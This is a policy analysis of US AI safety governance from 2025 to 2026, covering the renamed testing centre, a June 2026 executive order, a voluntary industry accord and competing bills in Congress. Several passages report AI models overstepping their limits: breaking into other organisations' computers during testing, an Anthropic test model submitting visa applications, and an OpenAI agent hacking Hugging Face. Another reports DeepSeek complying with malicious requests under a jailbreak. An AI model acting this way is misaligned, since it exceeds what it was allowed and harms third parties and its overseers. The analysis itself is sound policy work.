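The measures that were easiest to undo mostly disappeared first. The Department of Homeland Security's AI board had 22 members, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, and advised on AI in systems such as power grids. The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees at once, so probably no one considered the board's work on AI before ending it.

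The reporting duty depended entirely on the order. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required developers to report every quarter, but it did not finish the regulation before Biden left office. A finished regulation might have lasted a few months longer, but the new administration could still have dropped it, as it did the diffusion rule. Biden's officials published that rule a week before the inauguration. It sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Formal repeal takes time, but Commerce announced two days before most of the rule's requirements were to apply that it would not enforce them.

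The guidance on agencies' own use of AI lasted better, partly because acts of Congress from 2020 and 2022 also called for such guidance. Trump's budget office could rewrite the guidance but had to keep some version of it. The office kept the chief AI officers and still told agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them, study their likely effects and monitor them afterwards.

The limits on chip sales to China, which Ben Buchanan and colleagues had worked on in 2021 and 2022, had support in both parties. Even so, Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

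### From safety institute to CAISSI

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, left in early February 2025. A few days later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The American delegation included nobody from the institute.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new instructions dropped the word "safety" but gave it much the same role as Biden's national security memorandum had eight months earlier. CAISI would be AI companies' main government contact for testing and would look for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to resist foreign regulation of American companies, a task that Biden's officials had not given it.

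The opening of the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Chiang reproduces online, called technological dominance a national security imperative. In the plan, the administration asked CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks and to examine Chinese models, including for signs of Communist Party censorship. CAISI published its first study of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026.

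CAISI was also still testing American systems. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

CAISI stopped publishing its test results in June 2026. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Budd (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the government had told CAISI to stop. He argued that published results help outside researchers, and that the DeepSeek studies had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the National Security Agency should have a role, but wanted it to work with CAISI,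 and CAISI to publish as much as possible.

A detailed report on how well a model breaks into computers could help attackers, which is a reasonable argument for withholding it, but this hardly applies to a summary of which models are riskier. The halt also came a week after Trump signed an order giving other agencies the lead in testing, so it may have had as much to do with who was in charge as with the danger of publishing.

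CAISI's leadership also changed. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, became director in late April 2026 after the administration replaced its first choice, Collin Burns, within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, reported on 20 July that Fall had resigned after about three months. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

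By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in 18 months, after Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### A new order, sixteen months later

In Trump's first 16 months back in office, the federal government neither replaced the reporting duty nor created a general system for reviewing models before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary review system. The order takes up three pages in the Federal Register, compared with 36 for Biden's.

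A developer can ask whether a model it is building is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this using the classified tests. If the model qualifies, the developer can offer the government up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Early access is meant to let defenders find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use the model to look for them.

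The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. It notes that the voluntary system will miss risks if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

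Officials finished the framework for voluntary access by the deadline of 1 August. Three days later they briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on it at the White House, but they did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported some of its contents, citing people familiar with it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are among the most capable and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. It seems to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington. While a model is under review, the company's own staff would have only limited access to it. This could reduce the risk that a company may use a dangerous model internally before anyone outside has examined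 it, a risk that many earlier proposals ignored.

People who otherwise agree on little objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" that was likely to be more burdensome than anything Biden had done. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted the job done by a civilian agency that Congress and the public could question.

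### How voluntary was it?

The order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a compulsory licence, which makes Thierer's complaint sound odd. But it left the government's other legal powers unchanged, and in June the Commerce Department used one of them to place Anthropic's new models under export controls because it worried they were too good at offensive hacking. These controls require a company to get a licence before supplying certain technology to foreign customers. For a model that people around the world use over the internet, that can amount to an order to stop offering it, and the Congressional Research Service describes the government as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

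Commerce lifted the controls after about two weeks. According to Mitchell, Anthropic said at the time that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This suggests that CAISI's testers still mattered when the government needed a quick technical judgement, even though the June order had given them no formal role. But the public learned of the judgement from Anthropic, whose own product was being tested. CAISI had published nothing that would let outsiders see how hard it had tried to defeat the safeguards, and Anthropic's statement doesn't show that the tests were why Commerce lifted the controls.

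The episode must have affected how companies saw the framework in August. Participation was voluntary, but developers had just watched Commerce hold back a competitor's models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a new Senate bill requiring approval before any advanced model is released would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

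Calling this a licensing system probably overstates it. A licensing system has published criteria, and a company that meets them gets its licence. Since June 2026, companies have had no public standard to meet, but also no general duty to ask permission. Biden's order compelled developers to hand over information but gave officials no way to stop a release. Trump's officials mostly make requests, but they have shown that they can stop a release. The government therefore has more power over a single dangerous model than it had in 2024, but its use of that power is harder to predict or check.

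### The September accord

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. Trump met the industry's leaders at the White House on 29 September, and six companies agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Later statements name SpaceX, xAI's parent company. The four commitments centred on independent audits and strong internal controls. Trump called them "morally binding", which in practice means nobody can enforce them in court.

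Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the same event, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump said he would also create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

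A few days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Members can use the powers of their own offices, but the task force itself has no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

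The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They put Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, in charge of building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and successful attempts to bypass safeguards. But the meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton may instead let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

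The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December after a meeting with the task force. By 31 December, each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

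These dates are an improvement, because by January anyone will be able to ask a company who its auditor is. How useful the audits are will depend on what the auditors can see and whether they can publish it. Companies will also choose and presumably pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed will have a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, but there the law sets standards and a regulator inspects the auditors.

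### The two sets of measures compared

The 2026 measures cover much of the same ground as Biden's. The table counts the testing agreements of 2024 among the earlier measures.

| | Biden's measures, 2023–24 | Trump's measures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company promises | Eight, from 16 companies in the end | Four, from six companies |
| Deadlines for the promises | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
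| Outside scrutiny | Companies promised some outside testing before release | Companies promised to hire outside auditors |
| Compulsory reports | Yes, on training, security and safety tests | None in the June order; a system for reporting incidents is in preparation |
| Which models count | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that pass a secret threshold for cyber ability |
| Government testing | Voluntary, under agreements with two companies | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get access |
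| Leading agencies | Commerce, with NIST doing the testing | Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA; NIST is consulted |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination, privacy, jobs | Mostly cyberattacks, with biosecurity and control of models added in October |
| Power to stop a release | None in the order | None in the order, but Commerce used export controls |
| What the public can see | The order, the guidance and the companies' promises | The order and the accord, but not the framework or new test results |

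The government's new way of picking models is better in one respect, because testing what a model can do is closer to what matters than counting the operations used to train it. But developers, and journalists with a reasonable estimate of a model's size, could check whether the model had passed Biden's threshold. Only the government and the companies it briefs can check whether a model passes the new one.

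Biden's measures were not fully open either. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public reporting of test results and left out other frontier developers. The two periods differ most on the harms that Biden's order tried to prevent in housing, health care and policing, which the June order and the accord do little to address.

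### Did the earlier work survive, or did Washington start again?

One reading is that Biden's officials built an institute that outlasted their administration. It stayed inside NIST through two name changes and was still testing models in the summer of 2026. Semafor reported on the day of the August briefing that the new framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. Companies that had been giving government testers early access since 2024 had less reason to resist when Trump asked for it. When Commerce had to decide what to do about Anthropic's models, it could call on people who already knew how to test safeguards. If the government had closed the institute in January 2025, it would have needed months to hire them.

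The other reading is that the models' growing capabilities forced Washington to act, and would have done so regardless of what Biden's staff had left behind. Trump had little interest in pre-release testing until models became good enough at hacking to threaten banks and power companies. Even then he called off the first signing in May, telling reporters he did not want anything to interfere with America's lead over China (Fortune (2026)). The companies signed the accord only after their own models had broken into other people's systems. In the June order, the administration blames its predecessor for burdening AI developers and assigns the work to the NSA, the Treasury and CISA. Officials who wanted to build on what the institute had learned would surely have put it in charge.

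The evidence suggests that the models prompted Trump's decision to act, since nothing about CAISI changed in the spring of 2026 that would explain his change of mind. But the action itself closely resembles the 2024 agreements, with voluntary access before release and tests run by government staff. This doesn't prove that officials copied the agreements, because Britain was doing the same thing and early access is a fairly obvious thing for a government to ask for.

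The methods and the companies' habit of cooperating probably survived best. ABC News reports departures from the centre, but the government has not said how many of the staff who worked there under Kelly remain. The compulsory reports were the only part of Biden's arrangements for testing and reporting on frontier models to disappear completely. They were also the only part that companies could not refuse, so the survival of the rest is as much evidence of what companies were willing to accept as of its designers' skill.

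### Closer to the president

By November 2026 the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The Associated Press reported that some critics worried this could politicise the government's decisions, and that officials might alter or play down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope for such a body was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could make policy in the public's interest. CAISSI's staff already had reason to be careful, because former officials who described the arrangement feared repercussions for people still working there.

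Others thought the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because CAISI had gained little from independence. It had little money, no permanent director, and a say only through NIST in the order that reorganised its field. Britain's experience also supports their view, since Ian Hogarth's taskforce reported directly to the prime minister in 2023, which helped it get staff, computers and access to models.

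But the British institute stayed in its own department and kept publishing. If its directors had softened a finding to please ministers, readers might have noticed from its later reports. CAISSI stopped publishing before it moved closer to the president, so the public would have no way of noticing a change in its findings. If CAISSI resumed publishing even short summaries of its tests, it would answer much of the criticism without moving anyone back to the Commerce Department.

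Safety-minded officials might move to the White House, but it is unclear whether anyone there will use their advice. The Super Intelligence Force has to settle its recommendations by February, and few people in government have tested as many frontier models as CAISSI's staff, so these officials may have more influence over the next few months than at any time since 2024. However, they would be advising a small group of political appointees, any of whom Trump can replace. The new reporting line is also informal, so the White House could end it without signing an order.

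## Does putting an AI safety body into law make it last?

In less than two years, the US testing body had three names, lost three directors and stopped publishing its results. Congress has given it money but has never passed a law establishing it, so it exists at the commerce secretary's discretion. Members of both parties now want to establish it in law. That would help in some ways, but the bill that has advanced furthest would have prevented very little of what went wrong in 2026.

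### How each measure comes undone

A president can revoke an executive order by signing another one. Repealing a final regulation takes longer, partly because the agency's reasons have to survive a court challenge. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration for dropping a car safety rule without adequately explaining why.

Congress can cancel a recent regulation more quickly, though. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, it needs only simple majorities and the president's agreement, and the agency may not then issue a similar regulation without a new law. An administration that finishes a rule in its last months therefore risks losing the rule and the chance to try again. An agency can also stop enforcing a rule, as the Commerce Department did with Biden's worldwide limits on chip sales.

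An annual appropriation expires on 30 September without anyone having to undo it. A president who wants the money gone sooner can ask Congress to cancel it, and can withhold it for 45 days while Congress considers the request. In August 2025 Trump made such a request for foreign aid less than 45 days before the money expired, and the Supreme Court let him withhold about $4 billion.

Of the ways to set up an AI safety body, a statute is the hardest to undo, mostly because opponents usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate on repealing it. A minority of senators can therefore protect an existing law, but they can also stop Congress from passing a new one or improving a bad one.

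### What the research on survival found

Political scientists long thought government agencies hardly ever died. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 federal bodies that existed in 1923, about 85 per cent, still existed in 1973. But this method misses every agency that opened and closed between those years.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis followed the agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62 per cent had ended. Political turnover was one of the main causes. An agency was in more danger when opponents of its original supporters came to power.

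Legal origin matters partly because agencies created by Congress tend to have more protection from presidential control. In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), Howell and Lewis compared 425 agencies set up between 1946 and 1995. They found that agencies the executive branch created by itself had much less of this protection, which includes fixed terms for leaders, boards with members from both parties, and a place outside the cabinet departments. Lewis later found that agencies with more protection lasted longer. So a statute that leaves these features out may not make an AI safety body last much longer.

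Executive orders often last longer than people expect. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), Sharece Thrower studied orders issued between 1937 and 2013 and found that a president was more likely to revoke an order if the president who issued it had held very different political views. Biden's AI order was highly vulnerable by this measure, since Trump had campaigned on revoking it.

Programmes created by statute are also vulnerable to political change. In *After Enactment* (2010), Berry, Burden and Howell studied federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress was more likely to end a programme when its party balance had shifted since the programme was enacted.

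These researchers could not randomly choose which agencies were backed by a statute. Congress tends to legislate for bodies that already have broad support, which would probably last longer anyway. The raw difference in survival between agencies with and without a statute therefore overstates the statute's effect. For an AI body, the studies suggest looking closely at who supports the law and what protection it contains.

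### Still in law, but closed

An agency can close without anyone repealing its statute, as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did. Congress created OTA in 1972 to explain scientific and technical questions to legislators. It employed about 200 people, cost roughly $22 million a year and produced around 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and wanted to show they could cut Congress's own spending. They gave OTA only enough money for the next year to shut down, and it closed in September 1995.

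The act that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is still in force, so Congress could revive the office just by appropriating money for it. Supporters have tried several times over three decades and failed. OTA mainly produced advice for legislators, so few people outside Congress noticed an immediate loss when it closed. An AI testing body could have the same weakness.

In 2025 the executive branch did something similar to agencies that Congress was still funding. Congress had established the Education Department by law in 1979, but in March 2025 the administration announced cuts that would reduce its staff from 4,133 to about 2,200. In July the Supreme Court let the cuts go ahead while a lawsuit continued. A 1998 law had recognised the separate status of USAID, the foreign aid agency. Officials cancelled 83 per cent of its programmes, and the State Department took over what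 was left on 1 July.

The statutes still gave opponents grounds to sue officials for failing to do what Congress required. In April 2025 a judge blocked the dismissal of most staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress had created in 2010. Nobody could bring an equivalent case over Biden's AI order, because once Trump had revoked it there was no duty left to enforce.

### Can Congress protect a director?

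Congress has sometimes tried to protect agencies by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders. The Supreme Court allowed this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), and Congress gave many other commissions the same protection.

*Trump v. Slaughter* put that precedent in question. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without claiming inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the causes the law requires. In September 2025 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to keep Slaughter out of office while it considered the case. It also agreed to consider whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* and whether courts can reinstate a dismissed official at all. At the hearing that December, most justices seemed sympathetic to the president.

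The director of an AI testing centre would be in a different legal position from an FTC commissioner. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would probably count as an "inferior officer", meaning one who works under other appointees. Since the 1880s the Supreme Court has let Congress limit the removal of some inferior officers. In 2020 it said this exception covers those with limited duties and no power to make policy. A director who only tests models and publishes reports might qualify, but one who licenses auditors or writes binding rules would have a weaker case. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving the director such powers and limiting the director's removal.

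### What the AI Security and Innovation Act would provide

The leading bill, Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, includes no protection for the director. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The fullest version is the replacement text written for that committee meeting, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST within 60 days of becoming law.

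The centre would measure the risks of AI systems, test American and foreign models, and agree on voluntary tests with companies. It would look at threats to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The director would have no power to make or enforce rules.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. The annual amount would double the centre's current funding, but it is less than a quarter of what the British institute reports spending each year. Congress would still have to appropriate the money every year, and it has already funded the centre without such a law. According to Roll Call, Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's Republican chairman,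 Brian Babin, also favoured a larger sum.

The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. That is well above the main federal pay scale and might attract some researchers from industry. But the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers by the spring of 2024. The limit is also badly drafted, because it applies to everyone appointed "under this subsection", which also contains the secretary's general power to appoint staff. Read literally, it could limit the whole centre to 15 people. Obernolte surely didn't intend this, and he offered an amendment to remove the limit, but he withdrew that one as well.

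The centre's section of the law would expire five years after enactment, ending the centre's legal basis and not just the permission to fund it. This is more serious than an expired authorization, which Congress often ignores. The Congressional Budget Office counted more than $500 billion of appropriations for 2024 to programmes whose authorizations had lapsed. Opponents of an agency created by statute normally need the votes to abolish it, but after five years the centre's supporters would need the votes to renew its legal basis. A future secretary could perhaps keep the centre open without a law, as secretaries do now, but would have to explain why Congress had let the section expire.

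### Would it have helped in 2026?

The bill would not have protected Collin Burns, the director who lost the job within days in April. It requires the director to be qualified but sets no fixed term and no grounds for dismissal, so the secretary could fire a director at any time. The bill also might not have filled the vacancy after Chris Fall left in July. It gives the secretary three months after it becomes law to appoint a director, but sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves.

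The bill would not have prevented the halt to publication. The director "may" publish evaluations as they think appropriate, so a director whose superiors wanted silence could legally publish nothing. A version dated six days earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the director to publish standards, guidelines and best practices, but not test results. The replacement dropped this duty and added that the centre's publications should go through NIST's internal review where practicable.

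The secretary would, however, have to send two congressional committees a yearly report that includes any new AI capabilities likely to affect national or economic security. If this requirement had been in force in 2026, legislators would have had a firmer basis for asking what the centre had found. But the secretary would write the report, not the director, and once a year is infrequent for a technology that changes this fast.

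The renaming is the only event that the bill would clearly have made harder, because only Congress can change a name in a statute. A president can still allow another name in practice, as Trump did in September 2025 when he let the Defense Department use "Department of War" as a secondary title, but an unofficial name does little harm in itself. The bill is also inconsistent about the body's name, since its new entry for the table of contents still calls it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

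Placing the centre in NIST would make it harder for the White House to take over the whole organisation. The only move the bill mentions is to another part of the Commerce Department, and any study of such a move would have to go to Congress. But in November the White House asked senior officials to report to it informally and reportedly planned to move three of them. Federal law already lets departments lend staff to White House offices, and the bill would not change that.

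The president's office would also have to include the director in any discussion between agencies on AI policy that it convenes, and the director could send advice directly to the National Security Council. This is probably the bill's most useful clause. Trump's June order gave the National Security Agency the power to decide which models to review, while the testing centre had a say only through its parent agency. With the clause in force, the director should have been included in discussions when officials were designing that order, though they could still have ignored the director's advice.

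Access can also come without a law. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes that Fall joined talks with Anthropic in June, when the government needed technical help. The clause would matter more in quiet periods, or when officials do not want to hear from the centre. The clause would presumably cover the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Jay Clayton chairs. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton and the White House science adviser when they wanted a broader approach to AI safety. The task force now makes decisions on AI, and a testing centre without a seat on it will find it hard to influence them.

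One clause might have made matters worse. It would exempt the information companies gave the centre from freedom of information requests and bar any government body from using it to regulate their related activities. This should encourage companies to cooperate. But if a company gave the centre a model and documents showing that the model could break into banks, then, read literally, the clause would stop the Commerce Department from using those documents to justify restricting the model, and the government would need evidence from elsewhere.

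The ban on regulation applies only to the centre's director, so it would not have prevented the summer's restrictions either. The Commerce Department used other powers to put Anthropic's models under export controls. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's wider arrangements as a de facto licensing system. The government can still control AI tightly when its testing centre is weak, but the decisions may then be made by officials with less technical knowledge and fewer public rules to follow.

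### The other proposals

Attempts to create a federal AI safety body by law go back several years. One earlier Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have put the office in the Commerce Department. In 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

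The Future of AI Innovation Act is closer to the House bill. MeriTalk reports that a version cleared a Senate committee by voice vote in 2024 but did not become law, and that two senators from each party reintroduced it in February 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would put the centre into the law that governs NIST, with no expiry date. The centre would also have a consortium of companies, academics and other outsiders to consult at least quarterly. But the section on the centre provides no money, and the testing would be voluntary. Only the centre could see information that a company had marked as confidential, so it could not pass such details of a dangerous model to the NSA without the company's agreement.

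Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed going much further in June 2026, when they released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would put the centre into law and override some state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the centre would get $100 million a year for three years, the power to charge fees, and freedom to pay experts more than the usual federal scale. It would also license independent organisations to audit the largest developers. Because it could grant and withdraw licences, the centre would have real leverage over the auditors and, through them, some over the companies.

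In July the two sponsors moved the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The new bill omits the centre and would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write binding rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*).

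*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the definitions creates this post. The bill authorizes no money for the office, gives it no special hiring powers and lets it charge only very limited fees. The commerce secretary would choose the under secretary without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one. The essay predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office", which seems right unless Congress fills the gaps. Finding an under secretary and recruiting a team could easily take most of the 180 days.

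The bill grants much stronger powers in emergencies. The commerce secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. These orders would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model on those grounds.

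Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have had to state in writing why it held back Anthropic's models in June and the conditions for their release. The department might still have used export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals. Even so, a law like this could make government power both more secure and easier to check.

The table compares where the main proposals stood in early December 2026.

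| Proposal | Who would do the work | Money | Powers over companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Centre in NIST | $20 million a year | None | Cleared a House committee in June |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Centre in NIST | No sum for the centre | None | Introduced in the Senate in February |
| Great American AI Act | Centre in the Commerce Department | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | Compulsory audits and reports | Draft; largely overtaken by the FRONTIER Act on frontier models |
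| FRONTIER Act | New under secretary | No sum; limited fees | Binding rules, audits, emergency orders | In House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | To be settled in the bill's text | To be settled | Safety frameworks, incident reports, penalties, emergency powers | Outline published in November |
| Sanders–Casar bill | New Department of AI | To be settled | Approval before release; a ban on superintelligence | Announced in September |

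Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the newest of these, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November and asked for comments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act resembles the FRONTIER Act but would let states pass stricter laws. The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new department had written rules, but it is unlikely to pass (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

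Eleven AI bills had left committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act is still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan (2026), in *FRONTIER Act*). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

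### Britain and the EU

Britain's institute survived a change of government without a statute, largely because both main parties wanted it. A prime minister's support also counts for more in Britain, because the government normally controls Parliament. For the same reason, a hostile prime minister could close the institute quickly. The lack of a law has hurt the institute most in its dealings with companies, which can refuse to give it a model.

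The European Commission created the EU's AI Office by a decision in January 2024, and could reorganise it the same way. But the AI Act gives the Commission duties and powers over general-purpose models, which it carries out through the Office. A new Commission would still have to supervise the companies even if it renamed the Office or replaced its head. To end that duty, it would have to propose a change to the Act and win approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

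EU lawmakers can amend the AI Act, and they did so when the Digital Omnibus delayed its rules on high-risk uses. Because those rules were in a statute, changing them was slow and public, and the companies affected had to keep preparing in the meantime. The AI Office's powers come from duties that the AI Act places on companies, while the AI Security and Innovation Act contains no such duties.

### Is it too early to legislate?

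A law could give an AI safety body more secure funding and standing. An agency with an authorization can cite an agreed figure when Congress writes the budget. Researchers may be more willing to leave a good job for a centre that the next secretary can't simply close. Companies would know which office to deal with, and other agencies would have to consult it. If officials stopped doing what the law required, legislators and perhaps the courts could hold them to it. These benefits are worth having even if a determined president could undo some of them.

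The case for waiting is that Congress may put the wrong thing into law and then leave it there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a version of this argument about a federal framework OpenAI had proposed. The framework's most important requirements, such as tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. A law that requires audits before anyone knows how to do them well may produce a lot of bad audits and a profession with an interest in keeping the standard low.

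The FRONTIER Act shows how a weak rule could get stuck. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and lets the under secretary raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a model as capable as one at the threshold today would need only an eighth as much, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The law would no longer cover that model, and the under secretary could not change the threshold to include it.

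The other example is the test that auditors would apply, under which a developer's safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases and double economic growth could use this test to justify almost any risk. The people who would benefit most might also differ from those who would bear the harm.

A flawed federal law does more harm if it also overrides state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. California's SB 53 is modest, but it is already in force. If Congress replaced state powers with an unfunded office, the public could end up less protected.

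Waiting also has drawbacks. Without a law, the centre has been losing people and influence, while officials make larger decisions about AI each month. Immature methods are also a much better reason to delay detailed duties on companies than to delay a law that sets up and funds a competent testing centre. Congress can require the centre to publish a summary of each test, with an exception for dangerous details, without knowing how to audit a frontier model. It can also set a deadline for filling a vacancy without settling on the right computing threshold.

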